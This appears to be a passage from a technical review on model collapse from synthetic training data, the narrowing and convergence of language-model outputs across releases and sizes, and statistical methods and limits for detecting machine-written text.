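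A fixed bias is the more realistic assumption for overly typical output. Chatbots' tendency to choose "oak" or compare time to a river doesn't come from drawing too few samples, so collecting more of their answers would not correct it.

Dohmatob and colleagues also trained versions of GPT-2 on simple stories mixed with another model's imitations of them. With moderate amounts of imitation, the models improved more slowly as training data increased. The researchers expect an eventual plateau, but the experiment did not clearly reach one. When they trained only on imitations, larger models did better than smaller ones with fewer than about 10 billion tokens and worse with more than 30 billion, so greater size did not reliably protect the models.

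### Eight definitions of collapse

Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. Three define it as a rise in average error on real data, whether catastrophic, of any size, or without limit. Four describe changes in the distribution of the model's output: its variance shrinks to zero, its peaks disappear or merge, its rare cases vanish, or the model starts producing things that never occur in real data. The eighth is a change in how quickly error falls as the amount of data grows.

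Researchers can therefore disagree about whether the same result shows a collapse. When Alemohammad and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 on real faces plus a growing number of generated ones, the Fréchet inception distance between new and real images doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They counted this as a collapse because the images were worse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same curve as evidence that accumulating data prevents collapse, because the distance had stopped growing.

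Even a single proof can mix definitions of model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues prove that, for a normal distribution, the expected distance between the latest model and the original data grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that this happens because the mean drifts at random and nothing pulls it back, not because the variance shrinks. A model can therefore drift far from the original data without its output being too typical.

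More recent papers don't share one definition of collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines it as an error significantly higher than the same amount of natural data would give. Under this definition, adding model output to a small natural dataset could improve a model and still count as collapse, because the model is compared with one trained on extra natural data, which the developer may not have.

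The definitions most relevant to overly typical output concern variance and rare cases, but most accumulation experiments measured average loss, which is a poor test for rare cases. If a model makes a one-in-a-million event a thousand times rarer, the average loss rises by only about 0.00001 bits per draw. A model could lose many such cases without a visible change in its loss curve.

Schaeffer and colleagues make separate forecasts for different definitions of model collapse. They expect no catastrophic or unlimited rise in error, because real data remain available and developers keep improving their datasets. They do expect models to lose rare cases and some peaks of the distribution, but don't know how many or how quickly. Rylan Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo worked on both the review and the two accumulation papers, so the review is not an independent assessment of that work. Their forecast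 about rare cases is still notable, because they concede a problem that accumulation may not solve.

### Choosing which output to keep

Developers usually filter a model's output before training on it, and a good filter can remove errors that the next model would otherwise learn. In *Model Collapse Won't Happen* (2022), the essayist Gwern argues that people already filter output when they share good generated pictures and criticise bad ones, since it is easier to recognise a good picture than to make one.

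Filtering can also cause the loss of variety that accumulation would otherwise prevent. Suppose that, in the tree-height example, someone keeps all the old data but removes the tallest 5% and shortest 5% of each new batch. The remaining heights have 62% of the batch's variance. Adding the i-th batch then reduces the pool's variance by a fraction of about 0.38/i. The sum of these fractions grows without limit, unlike the sum of the 1/i² terms for unfiltered data. With large batches and an unchanged mean, 46% of the original variance remains after ten batches, 20% after 100 and 8% after 1,000.

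Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*. Their filter keeps the samples closest to some fixed target. Even when all earlier data stay in the pool, the mean moves to the target and the variance falls to zero, at least as fast as an inverse power of the number of rounds. They focus mainly on organisations, such as hospitals and banks, that can't share their records. A hospital that judges synthetic records by their similarity to those of its own patients will discard realistic records of the kinds of patients it rarely sees.

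In theory, comparing the output with the full real distribution solves the problem, but no single hospital has that distribution. Qiao and colleagues propose that organisations jointly build an approximate reference without exchanging raw data, and report that this reduced the loss of diversity in experiments. Their proof assumes a filter that always favours samples near one point, so it doesn't apply to every quality check. Such a filter does resemble a rater who prefers familiar text, and they note that choosing the best of several answers by preference has the same mathematical form.

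*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* finds that retraining on synthetic data need not cause collapse if an external verifier, either a person or a better model, supplies new information. *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that errors grow exponentially without enough real data, and proposes having models check their own output when real data are scarce.

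What the verifier checks probably matters as much as who does the checking. A program that marks maths answers right or wrong removes mistakes without favouring one correct method over another, whereas a filter that ranks stories by quality may discard good but unusual ones. No filter can restore something the generator no longer produces, such as a particular kind of tree in its drawings.

*Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) describes a related problem in statistical models that first select which variables to use. Accumulating data keeps the error bounded only if the selection step retains the variables that matter, because dropping one does harm before the extra data can help.

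*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) studies a process closer to current practice. In each round, a model generates a large set of candidate instructions, a selection step picks some of them, and a strong labeller supplies the answers. Each new model starts from the same base model and trains on all the verified examples so far, which avoids passing errors on through the weights. But the study defines collapse as worse performance on held-out tasks, so a model could avoid collapse in this sense and still give less varied answers.

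### How much of the data comes from models

The danger depends partly on how much model output gets into training data. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a February 2024 estimate from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, which implies that ChatGPT produced about a thousandth as many words each day as people did. This figure is old, and it is a poor guide to how much of the web is model output, because many chatbot replies stay in private conversations, while one published article can be copied to many sites.

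Developers can also keep using data from before chatbots were common. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the leading laboratories have already collected such data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, says that including real human data is the standard protection against collapse. But old data can't cover new events or slang, so developers still need some recent human writing.

The recent fall in pretraining loss, covered in the next section, is hard to reconcile with a catastrophic collapse. A gradual disappearance of rare cases is much harder to rule out, because it would barely affect pretraining loss. The clearest sign of narrowing in a current model comes from the version of Olmo 3 deliberately trained on the output of just two other models. That narrowing happened in a single round of training, so it is not evidence of a recursive process.

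Gwern gives another reason why model output on the web may do limited damage. If generated pictures have consistent faults, a later model can learn them as one style among many, just as it learns that melting watches belong in Salvador Dalí's paintings and not in photographs. Fortier and colleagues' results for text offer some support. Their base models became repetitive mainly after a chatbot-style greeting, as if they had learned chatbot writing as a separate style. However, this separation helps only when the context calls for human writing, and an assistant usually answers in the chatbot style.

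## Whether concentration fades with size and newer releases

Language models predict text better with each generation. If poor prediction caused overly typical output, the problem should fade as models improve. OpenAI and Anthropic published internal measurements of prediction in late 2026. Other researchers have compared the variety of answers from older and newer models, and smaller and larger ones.

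### The case for fading

A base model's log loss on human text is the entropy of the text, which is the same for every model, plus the divergence between the text and the model. If loss on the same texts drops, divergence therefore drops by the same amount. A model with no divergence would produce text no more typical than human text.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes this loss, also called log-perplexity, as a measure that AI developers could share. It uses natural logarithms (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). OpenAI's figures are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce major results in mathematics, according to a summary by overfeed.news (*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). Between GPT-3.5 and the last of these models, the typical probability of the correct token (the geometric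 mean) therefore rose from 37% to 47%, and the divergence fell by 0.23 nats, or a third of a bit, per token.

Most of the recent improvement came quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line with one bend to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers the mundane explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) adds the concerns that the test set is small and that OpenAI changed its tokenizer along the way. Longer tokens each carry more information, so losses per token are comparable across tokenizers only after a correction. But Anthropic's loss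 curve also falls, so the overall direction isn't in doubt.

Even a very good predictor's text can be distinguishable from human text, because divergence adds up over a passage. If a divergence of 0.01 nats per token remained, it would total 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. Someone who knew both distributions exactly could then typically identify a human passage with odds of about 22,000 to 1 (e¹⁰).

Zucchet and Linderman's proof and Cao and colleagues' measurements both point to too much entropy in base models. This also weakens the case for fading, which assumes that base models are too typical. Better prediction should therefore make base models less erratic, but people complain that assistants' output varies too little.

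### What pretraining loss leaves out

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. It also does not depend on supervised fine-tuning, which removed most of the variety in Olmo's Think models. An assistant's output could therefore remain narrow even if its base model were perfect.

Suppose a base model matched people exactly and gave one answer twice as often as another equally good one. In the earlier example of typicality bias, preference training raised probabilities to the power 6.7. That would turn odds of 2 to 1 into about 104 to 1. Improving the base model couldn't help, because the sharpening happens later, in preference training.

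Capability can also improve while loss stays the same. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering, had roughly equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that capability scores among open-weight reasoning models with the same base perplexity rise about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier. If post-training can change capability this much without affecting the loss, it can change variety too.

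OpenAI's test data are also narrow, since they come from the company's own code. A model can become much better at predicting code without changing which tree it names when asked for one.

### The one-word census by release

Parikh's census gives higher scores to more unusual answers, so newer assistants' scores should rise if their answers were becoming as varied as people's. On the tree question, for example, any answer but "oak" scores at least 4.3 bits. Most of the students named another tree, so a model that answered like them would average at least 3 bits, while one that always said "oak" would score close to zero.

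Parikh examined 58 models from six providers with at least five releases each and found that later models tended to score lower, meaning they were more conventional. The rank correlation between release order and score within a provider's models was −0.27. Shuffling the order of releases produced a correlation at least that strong about 4% of the time.

Models within a provider's list differ in tier as well as release order, because companies sell larger and smaller models in each generation. Google's list, for example, starts with Gemini 2.5 Pro and ends with a model from the cheaper Flash tier. When Parikh compared only models in similar tiers, the correlation weakened to −0.12, which could easily be due to chance. For flagship models alone, it was −0.06.

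The weak average combines clear declines with one reversal. These are the four providers whose models became more conventional:

| Models | Early score | Late score | Correlation within a tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 2.06 bits (GPT-3.5) | 1.24 (GPT-6.1 Sol) | −0.47 |
| Gemini | 2.11 (2.5 Pro) | 1.20 (3.8 Flash) | −0.89 (Flash models) |
| Grok | 1.82 (4.20) | 1.20 (4.7) | −0.60 |
| Qwen | 1.98 (2.5 72B) | 1.20 (largest 3.8) | −0.70 (flagships) |

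DeepSeek's scores moved up and down. Claude's fell from 2.29 bits for Claude 3 Haiku to 1.00 for Opus 4.5, the lowest in the census, and then partly recovered in the fifth generation. Fable 5 scored 1.76, Opus 5 scored 1.67 and Sonnet 5.5 scored 1.98, but Sonnet 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 stayed between 1.19 and 1.35. Without Claude, the correlation within tiers is −0.40. Parikh decided to exclude Claude after seeing the data, so this correlation is weaker evidence than it looks.

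The Claude reversal is mostly a change in *which* answers the models give. In eight attempts at each question, Opus 4.5 gave an average of 1.2 different answers and Sonnet 5.5 gave 1.5. Claude 3 Haiku gave about two in only four attempts, on 31 of the 96 questions. A user who repeatedly asks Sonnet 5.5 the same question will get a less standard answer than Opus 4.5 would give, but Sonnet 5.5 will usually repeat that answer each time. Over the same period, GPT models fell from 2.6 different answers (GPT-3.5) to 1.7 (GPT-6.1 Sol).

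To check whether older models looked unusual just because recent ones make up most of the panel, Parikh rescored every model against panels with equal numbers from three eras. The ranking hardly changed. The decline was larger where the models already agreed. In categories where one answer accounted for at least 80% of the total, the providers' oldest models averaged 1.04 bits and their newest 0.48. In the most varied categories, the average fell from 2.90 to 2.51.

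OpenAI's models allow a rough comparison between pretraining loss and how conventional a model's answers are. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 and then improved a great deal. In the census, scores fell from 1.70 bits for GPT-4 Turbo to 1.47 for GPT-5, so answers became slightly more conventional while the loss was nearly flat. After the loss began to fall quickly, scores ranged from 1.24 to 1.99 with no upward trend. Better base models have not made GPT's answers noticeably less conventional. Each score has an uncertainty of about 0.2 bits, so a small effect is still possible.

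Some of the trend may come from reasoning before answering, which early chatbots did not do and many recent ones do by default. Switching reasoning off made 22 of 25 models less conventional and raised the average score of all 25 by 0.56 bits, which is about two thirds as large as the decline from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1 Sol. Nobody has rerun the comparison between releases with reasoning off throughout, so it is unclear how much of the decline would remain.

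### Longer answers over three years

One-word answers can't show whether stories and ideas are also becoming more alike. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) gave two sets of open-ended prompts to 68 models from 12 developers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. One set was the Alternate Uses Task, a psychological test in which people think of original uses for an everyday object such as a shoe. The other was 100 real user requests from the collection used in *Artificial Hivemind*.

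The researchers sorted the models into nine groups by release date. Within each group, they measured the embedding distance between answers that models from different developers gave to the same prompt. For alternate uses, the average distance fell from about 0.50 in the oldest group to below 0.40 in the newest. For the user requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32, mostly since 2025.

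To check that a few large model families weren't driving the result, Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times with one randomly chosen model per developer in each group. The trend was downward for both sets every time, so the result probably doesn't depend on which models they picked. But every repetition used the same prompts, and the larger decline is based on only ten objects.

Changes in format could account for some of the convergence. The researchers turned each model's whole list of uses into a single embedding, so lists that became more similar in length or layout would count as more alike even if their ideas differed as much as before. This is a particular concern for the user requests, where the fitted decline over the whole period is only about 0.013. Patel and colleagues suggest controlling for length as a next step.

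The study has no human baseline. Because it took one answer per model and prompt, it measures whether *different* models are converging and can't show whether any one model repeats itself more than its predecessors did. Parikh's exact matching avoids the problem with format, and its results show the same trend for most providers. Neither study found evidence that newer models in general are becoming more varied.

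### Larger and smaller models of one generation

Newer models are often larger, so a trend by release could really be an effect of size. Comparing models of different sizes from the same generation keeps the release date roughly constant. The census includes several such families:

| Family | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | 20B: 1.88 bits | | 120B: 1.32 |
| Nemotron 3 (Nvidia) | 30B: 2.09 | 120B: 1.38 | 550B: 1.25 |
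| Qwen 3.8 (Alibaba) | 27B: 1.57 | | 2.4T: 1.20 |
| Qwen 3.5 (Alibaba) | 9B: 1.45 | 27B: 1.28 | 122B: 1.35 |
| Granite 4.2 (IBM) | 8B: 1.72 | | 30B: 1.69 |
| Hermes 3 (community-tuned) | 70B: 1.81 | | 405B: 1.95 |

B stands for billion parameters and T for trillion. In the first three families the larger models are clearly more conventional, and in the other three the differences are within the margin of error. None of the families shows concentration fading with size. Yiming Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in *NoveltyBench* (2025), a benchmark that measures how varied models' outputs are. Larger models within a family were often less diverse than smaller ones, according to Parikh.

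One possible reason is that a larger network fits its post-training target more closely, so its output becomes narrower when the target is narrow. Developers often train small models differently from large ones, for instance by distillation, so even models in the same family may differ in more than size.

Variety doesn't always change steadily with size. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, had models write out the probability that a traveller would fly to each of 300 American airports, and repeated the request 20 times. The table shows how many destinations each of three Llama models from Meta named for a traveller leaving Indianapolis, and the average probability of the top destination across 20 traveller profiles.

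| Model | Destinations in one answer | Destinations in 20 answers | Probability of the top destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 29 | 100 | 9% |
| 70B | 19 | 32 | 17% |
| 405B | 30 | 54 | 17% |

The mid-sized model was the narrowest. In a single answer, the smallest and largest models named about the same number of places, so most of the smallest model's extra breadth came from naming different places in different answers. That could be variety or just inconsistency, and the study has no data on real travellers to settle which.

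The middle model was Llama 3.3, which Meta released only in that size, so these models differ in training recipe as well as in size. They also differed on which destinations were likely, and the two larger ones had the same top destination for only 30% of the traveller profiles. This experiment measured the distributions that models *describe*, and Jang and colleagues found that tuned models can describe far more variety than they produce.

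A third study, *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), looked for a preference for famous answers, which is a different effect from low variety. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions in which every wrong option was better known than the right one, measured by Wikipedia page visits. They correlated whether a model was right with the popularity of the option it chose. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, accuracy rose with size, but the correlation stayed between −0.82 and −0.89 from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They concluded that the bias does not shrink with size.

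The design largely guarantees that result. If the right answer is always the least popular option, every correct choice is an unpopular one, so even a model that guessed at random would show a strongly negative correlation. Accuracy is a fairer measure, because a real preference for famous names should cause more mistakes when the wrong options are famous. On questions from one dataset, Llama-3-8B's accuracy was 44.9% with random wrong options and 45.5% with famous ones. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the figures were 41.0% and 42.0%.

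The famous options reduced the accuracy of some more capable models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 58.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 62.8% to 55.4%. The smallest drop among the leading models was 5.6 points, for OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini. But some of the published figures conflict. Claude reportedly chose one of the two most popular options 50.5% of the time, which is impossible if it was right 58.7% of the time and the right answer was never one of those two. The study is therefore poor evidence for or against an effect of scale.

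### Two DeepSeek models from one base

The clearest evidence that the training recipe matters comes from V3-0324 and V3.2, two models that the Chinese company DeepSeek built from the same V3 base model. For V3-0324, DeepSeek redid the post-training and added material generated by R1, its reasoning model. For V3.2, it continued training and used a new reinforcement learning recipe.

V3-0324 scored 1.61 bits in the census, near the middle of the 105 models. V3.2 scored 3.23 bits and was the third most unusual. The gap of 1.62 bits is almost twice the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and neither size nor a new pretraining run can explain it.

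The two models differ mainly in how widely they sample. V3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories, and V3.2 did so in seven. V3.2's answers included Esperanto and Swahili for languages and crimson for a colour. When Parikh reran the census at temperature 0, the scores were 1.48 and 2.03, so about a third of the gap remained. V3.2's most likely answers were therefore somewhat different too, and the two models' most common answers differed in 40 categories.

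Any answer that other models avoid raises the census score, so a high score doesn't make V3.2 more like people. Few people would answer "Esperanto" when asked to name a language. The comparison shows only that developers can greatly change how conventional a model is without pretraining a new one. DeepSeek's next models, V4 Flash and V4 Pro, scored 1.89 and 1.81, so the company did not keep V3.2's level of variety, and there is no sign that it was aiming for that level.

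Release dates are a poor guide to what future models will do, because models released at different times can differ in size, pretraining data, post-training and default settings. One decision about post-training can outweigh several years of the trend across releases.

### When a favourite word disappears

Readers often judge progress by whether familiar signs of machine writing remain. The best known is "delve". Trott's *Language models and language change* reviews a study that projected each word's frequency in biomedical abstracts from its earlier trend, then compared the projection with the actual frequency after ChatGPT appeared. "Delves" and "underscores" became more common than projected, as did ordinary words such as "crucial" and "potential". Other research found similar changes in podcasts and academic talks.

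In a 2025 analysis of abstracts on the preprint site arXiv, Mingmeng Geng and Roberto Trotta found that "delve" became rarer soon after people publicly identified it as a ChatGPT word in early 2024. "Significant", another word that ChatGPT uses unusually often, kept becoming more common. The drop does not show that models stopped using "delve", because authors who had heard about the word could delete it from their drafts.

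A model that stops using a word can still be just as repetitive in other ways. Replacing "delve" with "explore", for example, doesn't change a sentence's template, which is its sequence of parts of speech. The phrases "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" share a template but no content words. In research that Trott describes, film summaries written by models used common templates much more often than those written by people.

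Parikh's census tested 41 models in July 2026 and again in September and October. The most common gemstone changed from sapphire to diamond and the most common insect from ant to butterfly, but the answers as a whole differed only about as much as two random halves of the same data do. Gemstones were among the least concentrated categories, so a slight shift was enough to change the most common answer.

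The checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model show the separation more clearly. Between supervised fine-tuning and the end of reinforcement learning, "serendipity" fell from 14% to 2% of its answers to "Pick a word". Over the same stages, its answers across all 96 prompts became less varied, with average entropy falling from 1.35 bits to 1.09. Someone who tracked only "serendipity" would have wrongly concluded that the problem was nearly gone.

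## Detecting machine-written text by its predictability

A word like "delve" stops being a useful sign of machine writing once writers and developers know about it. Many automated detectors instead measure how predictable a whole text is to a language model. They assume that machine text is more predictable than human text. This assumption is reasonable because low temperatures, truncated sampling and post-training all shift probability toward likely words. But people also write predictable text, especially in formal writing.

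### The ideal test

Suppose someone knew exactly how probable a text x was as machine output and as human writing. The best test would use the ratio of the two:

Λ(x) = p(x | machine) / p(x | human)

The test flags the text if Λ is above some threshold. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test catches more machine texts at the same false-positive rate (the share of human texts wrongly flagged). Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, use this test to work out how well the best possible detector could do. No real detector can run this test, because nobody knows the probability that a person would write a given text.

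Perplexity is the simplest substitute for the likelihood ratio, but it estimates only the numerator, the text's probability as machine output. For example, a standard legal clause of 200 tokens might carry 400 bits of information under both the machine and human distributions, so its ratio is 1 and it is no evidence either way. Another passage of the same length might carry 500 bits as machine output and 520 as human writing, which makes it 2²⁰, or about a million, times as probable under the machine distribution. A perplexity test ranks the two the wrong way round, treating the clause as more machine-like because its perplexity is 4 and the other passage's is 5.7.

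### Perplexity and its corrections

Perplexity distinguishes human from machine text fairly well when the texts are of the same kind. Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, matched people's answers to questions with answers of similar length from ChatGPT or Mistral-7B, and measured the perplexity of both using small, older models such as GPT-2. The median perplexity of the machine answers was 24% to 45% of that of the human answers. Detectors are usually judged by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human text, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. Perplexity alone reached 0.89 to 0.93, and a scoring model with 117 million parameters did about as well as one with 1.5 billion.

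Both generators are now old. The researchers also sampled the Mistral answers at a temperature of 0.7 with top-p 0.9, which probably accounts for some of the answers' low perplexity.

Later methods compare a text's predictability with what one would expect in its context. DetectGPT, which Eric Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2023, has a second model make many slightly altered copies x̃ of the text and calculates

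d(x) = log p(x) − average of log p(x̃)

A text written by the scoring model tends to sit near a local peak of that model's distribution, so most alterations make it less probable and d is large. Altering human text tends to lower its probability less.

Fast-DetectGPT replaces the altered copies with a direct calculation. It adds up how far each token's information falls below the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, then divides the total by its standard deviation. In the earlier tree example, "oak" raises the score because it carries less information than the entropy, and "yew" lowers it because it carries more. Binoculars makes a similar correction with two related models. It divides the text's log-perplexity under one model by the cross-entropy between the two models' predictions, which is the average information that tokens drawn from one model's predictions would carry under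 the other.

These corrections partly make up for the missing human probability. A legal clause leaves few plausible next words, so its expected information is also low, and its low perplexity no longer suggests a machine wrote it. Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, checked this by comparing formal and informal texts, all written by people. The table shows how often each score ranked the formal text as more machine-like. An unbiased score would do so 50% of the time.

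| Score | Formal text ranked as more machine-like |
|---|---|
| Average rank of each word among the model's predictions (log scale) | 91% |
| Share of words that were the model's top prediction | 87% |
| Perplexity | 68% |
| Binoculars | 45% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 33% |

Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT don't penalise formal writers, but they can miss a lot of machine-written text. In one comparison by Smirnov, using text from generators new to the detectors, Binoculars caught 16% of machine texts, while a trained detector caught 97% at the same false-positive rate.

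### A model's own average entropy

Comparing information with entropy has a sound mathematical basis. The theorem behind the typical set of coin tosses assumes that the tosses are independent, but the words of a text depend on one another. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2025), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, prove a version for language models that doesn't need this assumption. For a text of N tokens, define

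l = −(1/N) Σ log₂ pₙ(yₙ)

h = (1/N) Σ H(pₙ)

where yₙ is the n-th token, pₙ is the model's distribution for that token given the text so far, and H is entropy. So l is the information the tokens actually carried, on average, and h is the information the model expected them to carry. If the model wrote the text, the chance that l and h differ by more than any fixed amount falls to zero as the text grows. The reason is that each token carries its expected information on average, so the deviations cancel out.

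A model usually has a lower h when writing a contract than when writing a surreal poem, but l should be close to h in both cases. When Fast-DetectGPT uses a single model, its score is (h − l) divided by the standard deviation, so plain samples from that model should score close to zero.

The tree example shows roughly how fast this happens. The information in one drawn word has a standard deviation of 0.93 bits. If 200 tokens came from similar distributions, their average information would have a standard deviation of 0.93/√200, or about 0.07 bits. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 would lower the average, as measured by the original distribution, from 2.27 bits to 2.04, making the text more than three standard deviations too predictable. The tester therefore has to know the sampling settings, or at least allow for them.

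Mudireddy and colleagues generated long texts with GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, and l stayed within two standard deviations of h throughout. They suggest flagging a text as the model's own if l is no more than three standard deviations above h. By a standard inequality, this test misses at most one in nine of the model's texts, and in practice it should miss far fewer.

The theorem covers only texts that the model wrote, so it doesn't prove that other texts must fail the test, and there is little evidence that they do. The researchers show an article from *Harper's Magazine* and a text from ChatGPT's o1 Pro that were both several standard deviations too surprising under Llama's probabilities. The second example matters more for detection in general because it shows that a machine-written text can fail Llama's test. The test checks whether a particular model wrote the text, and it requires that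 model's probabilities, which companies often keep private.

A detector that flags low perplexity can mistake a famous book for machine-written text. Llama had memorised the opening of *Alice in Wonderland* so well that its average entropy along the excerpt was only 0.11 bits per token, and the excerpt was even more predictable than that.

### A limit on every detector

A better scoring method can't help if human and machine text are nearly the same. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) bounds detection using the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of human and machine text. TV is half the sum, over all possible texts, of the absolute difference between each text's probabilities under the two distributions. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

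Any detector amounts to a list of texts that it would flag. The machine's probability of producing something on that list can exceed the human probability by at most TV. Therefore

true-positive rate ≤ false-positive rate + TV

AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate. The best conceivable curve starts at TV and rises in a straight line until it reaches 1. The area under it is

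AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.1, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.595, and one with a 1% false-positive rate can catch at most 11% of machine texts. Catching 90% at that rate would require a TV of at least 0.89.

Sadasivan and colleagues argue that detection will get harder because better models produce text closer to human text. As evidence, they compared the output of four sizes of GPT-2 with web text and found that the estimated total variation distance (TV) between the two fell as the models grew. They couldn't estimate TV over real token sequences, which are too numerous, so they divided the vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups. This grouping hides most differences between texts, so the true TV was probably much larger than the estimates.

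The trend is plausible for base models, which learn to match human text. It is much less clear for assistants, because post-training moves a model away from its base distribution and toward what raters prefer. Total variation distance also depends on the length of the text. It can be close to 1 for whole documents even when it is small for single sentences, just as a divergence of 0.01 nats per token adds up to strong evidence over a thousand tokens.

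### More text from the same source

Chakraborty and colleagues base their reply on this accumulation. Someone who suspects that a social media account is a bot can look at hundreds of posts instead of one. If the posts are independent and the TV for a single post isn't zero, the TV between collections of n posts approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. In difficult cases, the number of posts needed for a given AUROC is proportional to 1/TV², where TV is the single-post value, so halving it roughly quadruples the number needed.

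The two coins from the first section show the effect. The original lands heads 60% of the time and the cooled one about 62.4%. The table gives approximate limits for the ideal test.

| Tosses | TV | Best possible AUROC | Cooled coins caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 22% |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | over 0.999 | over 99% |

At an AUROC of 0.87, the test still misses almost four fifths of the cooled coins if it can wrongly flag no more than one in a hundred original coins.

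Real detectors also do better on longer passages. On news articles and encyclopedia paragraphs, the AUROC of several detectors rose from about 0.5 on very short passages to about 0.9 on longer ones. According to Chakraborty and colleagues, OpenAI found the same pattern with GPT-2 in 2019.

In another of their experiments, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 with one text to 0.97 with two from the same source. This jump is suspiciously large, because if a detector's scores follow bell curves, combining two independent texts should raise an AUROC of 0.73 to only about 0.81. The same passages may have appeared in both the training and test pairs, which would have let the classifier recognise them.

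The argument works best for bot accounts and worst for single documents. A teacher usually has one essay, can't ask for a hundred more written in the same way, and may not know whether one author wrote all of it. The theory can allow for sentences that depend on one another, although detection then requires more of them, but it still assumes that the whole collection comes from a single source.

### Trained detectors and formal writers

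The detectors with the best benchmark scores are pretrained networks, such as ELECTRA, that developers fine-tune on texts labelled as human or machine-written. In tests by Baidya and colleagues, five such networks had an AUROC of at least 0.994 on texts like those in their training data. Performance can collapse on other kinds of text. DeBERTa, one of the five, was fine-tuned on a mixed collection of ChatGPT answers. On a more conversational set of questions, its AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.61, whichever model had written the answers.

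A detector can score well by learning how two particular collections of text differ instead of how human and machine writing differ in general. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues, 2026), classifiers used 30 measurable features, such as vocabulary size and sentence structure. They did very well on one benchmark and reasonably on another, but much worse when the researchers trained them on one and tested them on the other. The most important features also differed between the benchmarks.

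Some of what detectors learn carries over to generators they haven't seen, and Smirnov tried to find out which part. A simple classifier that used ELECTRA's internal representation, with no fine-tuning of the network, had an AUROC of 0.752 on unseen generators, compared with 0.831 for the fully fine-tuned detector. About three quarters of the improvement over chance was therefore available before fine-tuning. Smirnov also split the fine-tuned detector's signal into an inherited part and a part added by fine-tuning, and the added part had an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.60 on new generators. Smirnov concludes that fine-tuning mostly amplifies a signal of how typical a text is, which the network had already acquired by learning to process language.

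Some experiments have changed a text's typicality without changing who wrote it. Smirnov raised the temperature of a generator whose output a detector had been catching, and 86 of 100 samples then passed as human. In an experiment that varied temperature and formality separately, temperature affected the score 2.6 to 8.6 times as much as formality did, depending on the detector. Another experiment corrected the grammar of essays by non-native English writers. The corrections kept the content and roughly the length, but the detector's estimated probability that a machine had written the essays rose by 15 to 21 percentage points. Similar edits to newspaper articles, which had few mistakes to correct, made almost no difference.

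These results show that typicality affects the score, but what "typicality" means here is less certain. When Smirnov matched human and machine texts on the network's internal measure, AUROC on new generators fell from 0.85 to 0.58. Matching them on perplexity under a separate language model barely changed the AUROC, so the internal measure must capture something that ordinary perplexity doesn't. The drop to 0.58 is also less surprising than it sounds, because the internal measure is closely related to the direction that separates the human and machine texts.

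The consequence for formal writers is clearer. At matched length, 74% to 98% of the output of commercial models from 2025 was more predictable than the median text by a professional human writer. A detector that relies on typicality will place polished human prose on the machine side. How many people it wrongly flags depends heavily on the threshold, as the results for the ELECTRA detector show:

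| Threshold chosen to | Formal human writing flagged |
|---|---|
| Flag 1% of the reference human texts | 40% |
| Catch 90% of machine texts similar to the training data | 5.5% |
| Catch 90% of machine texts from new generators | 69% |

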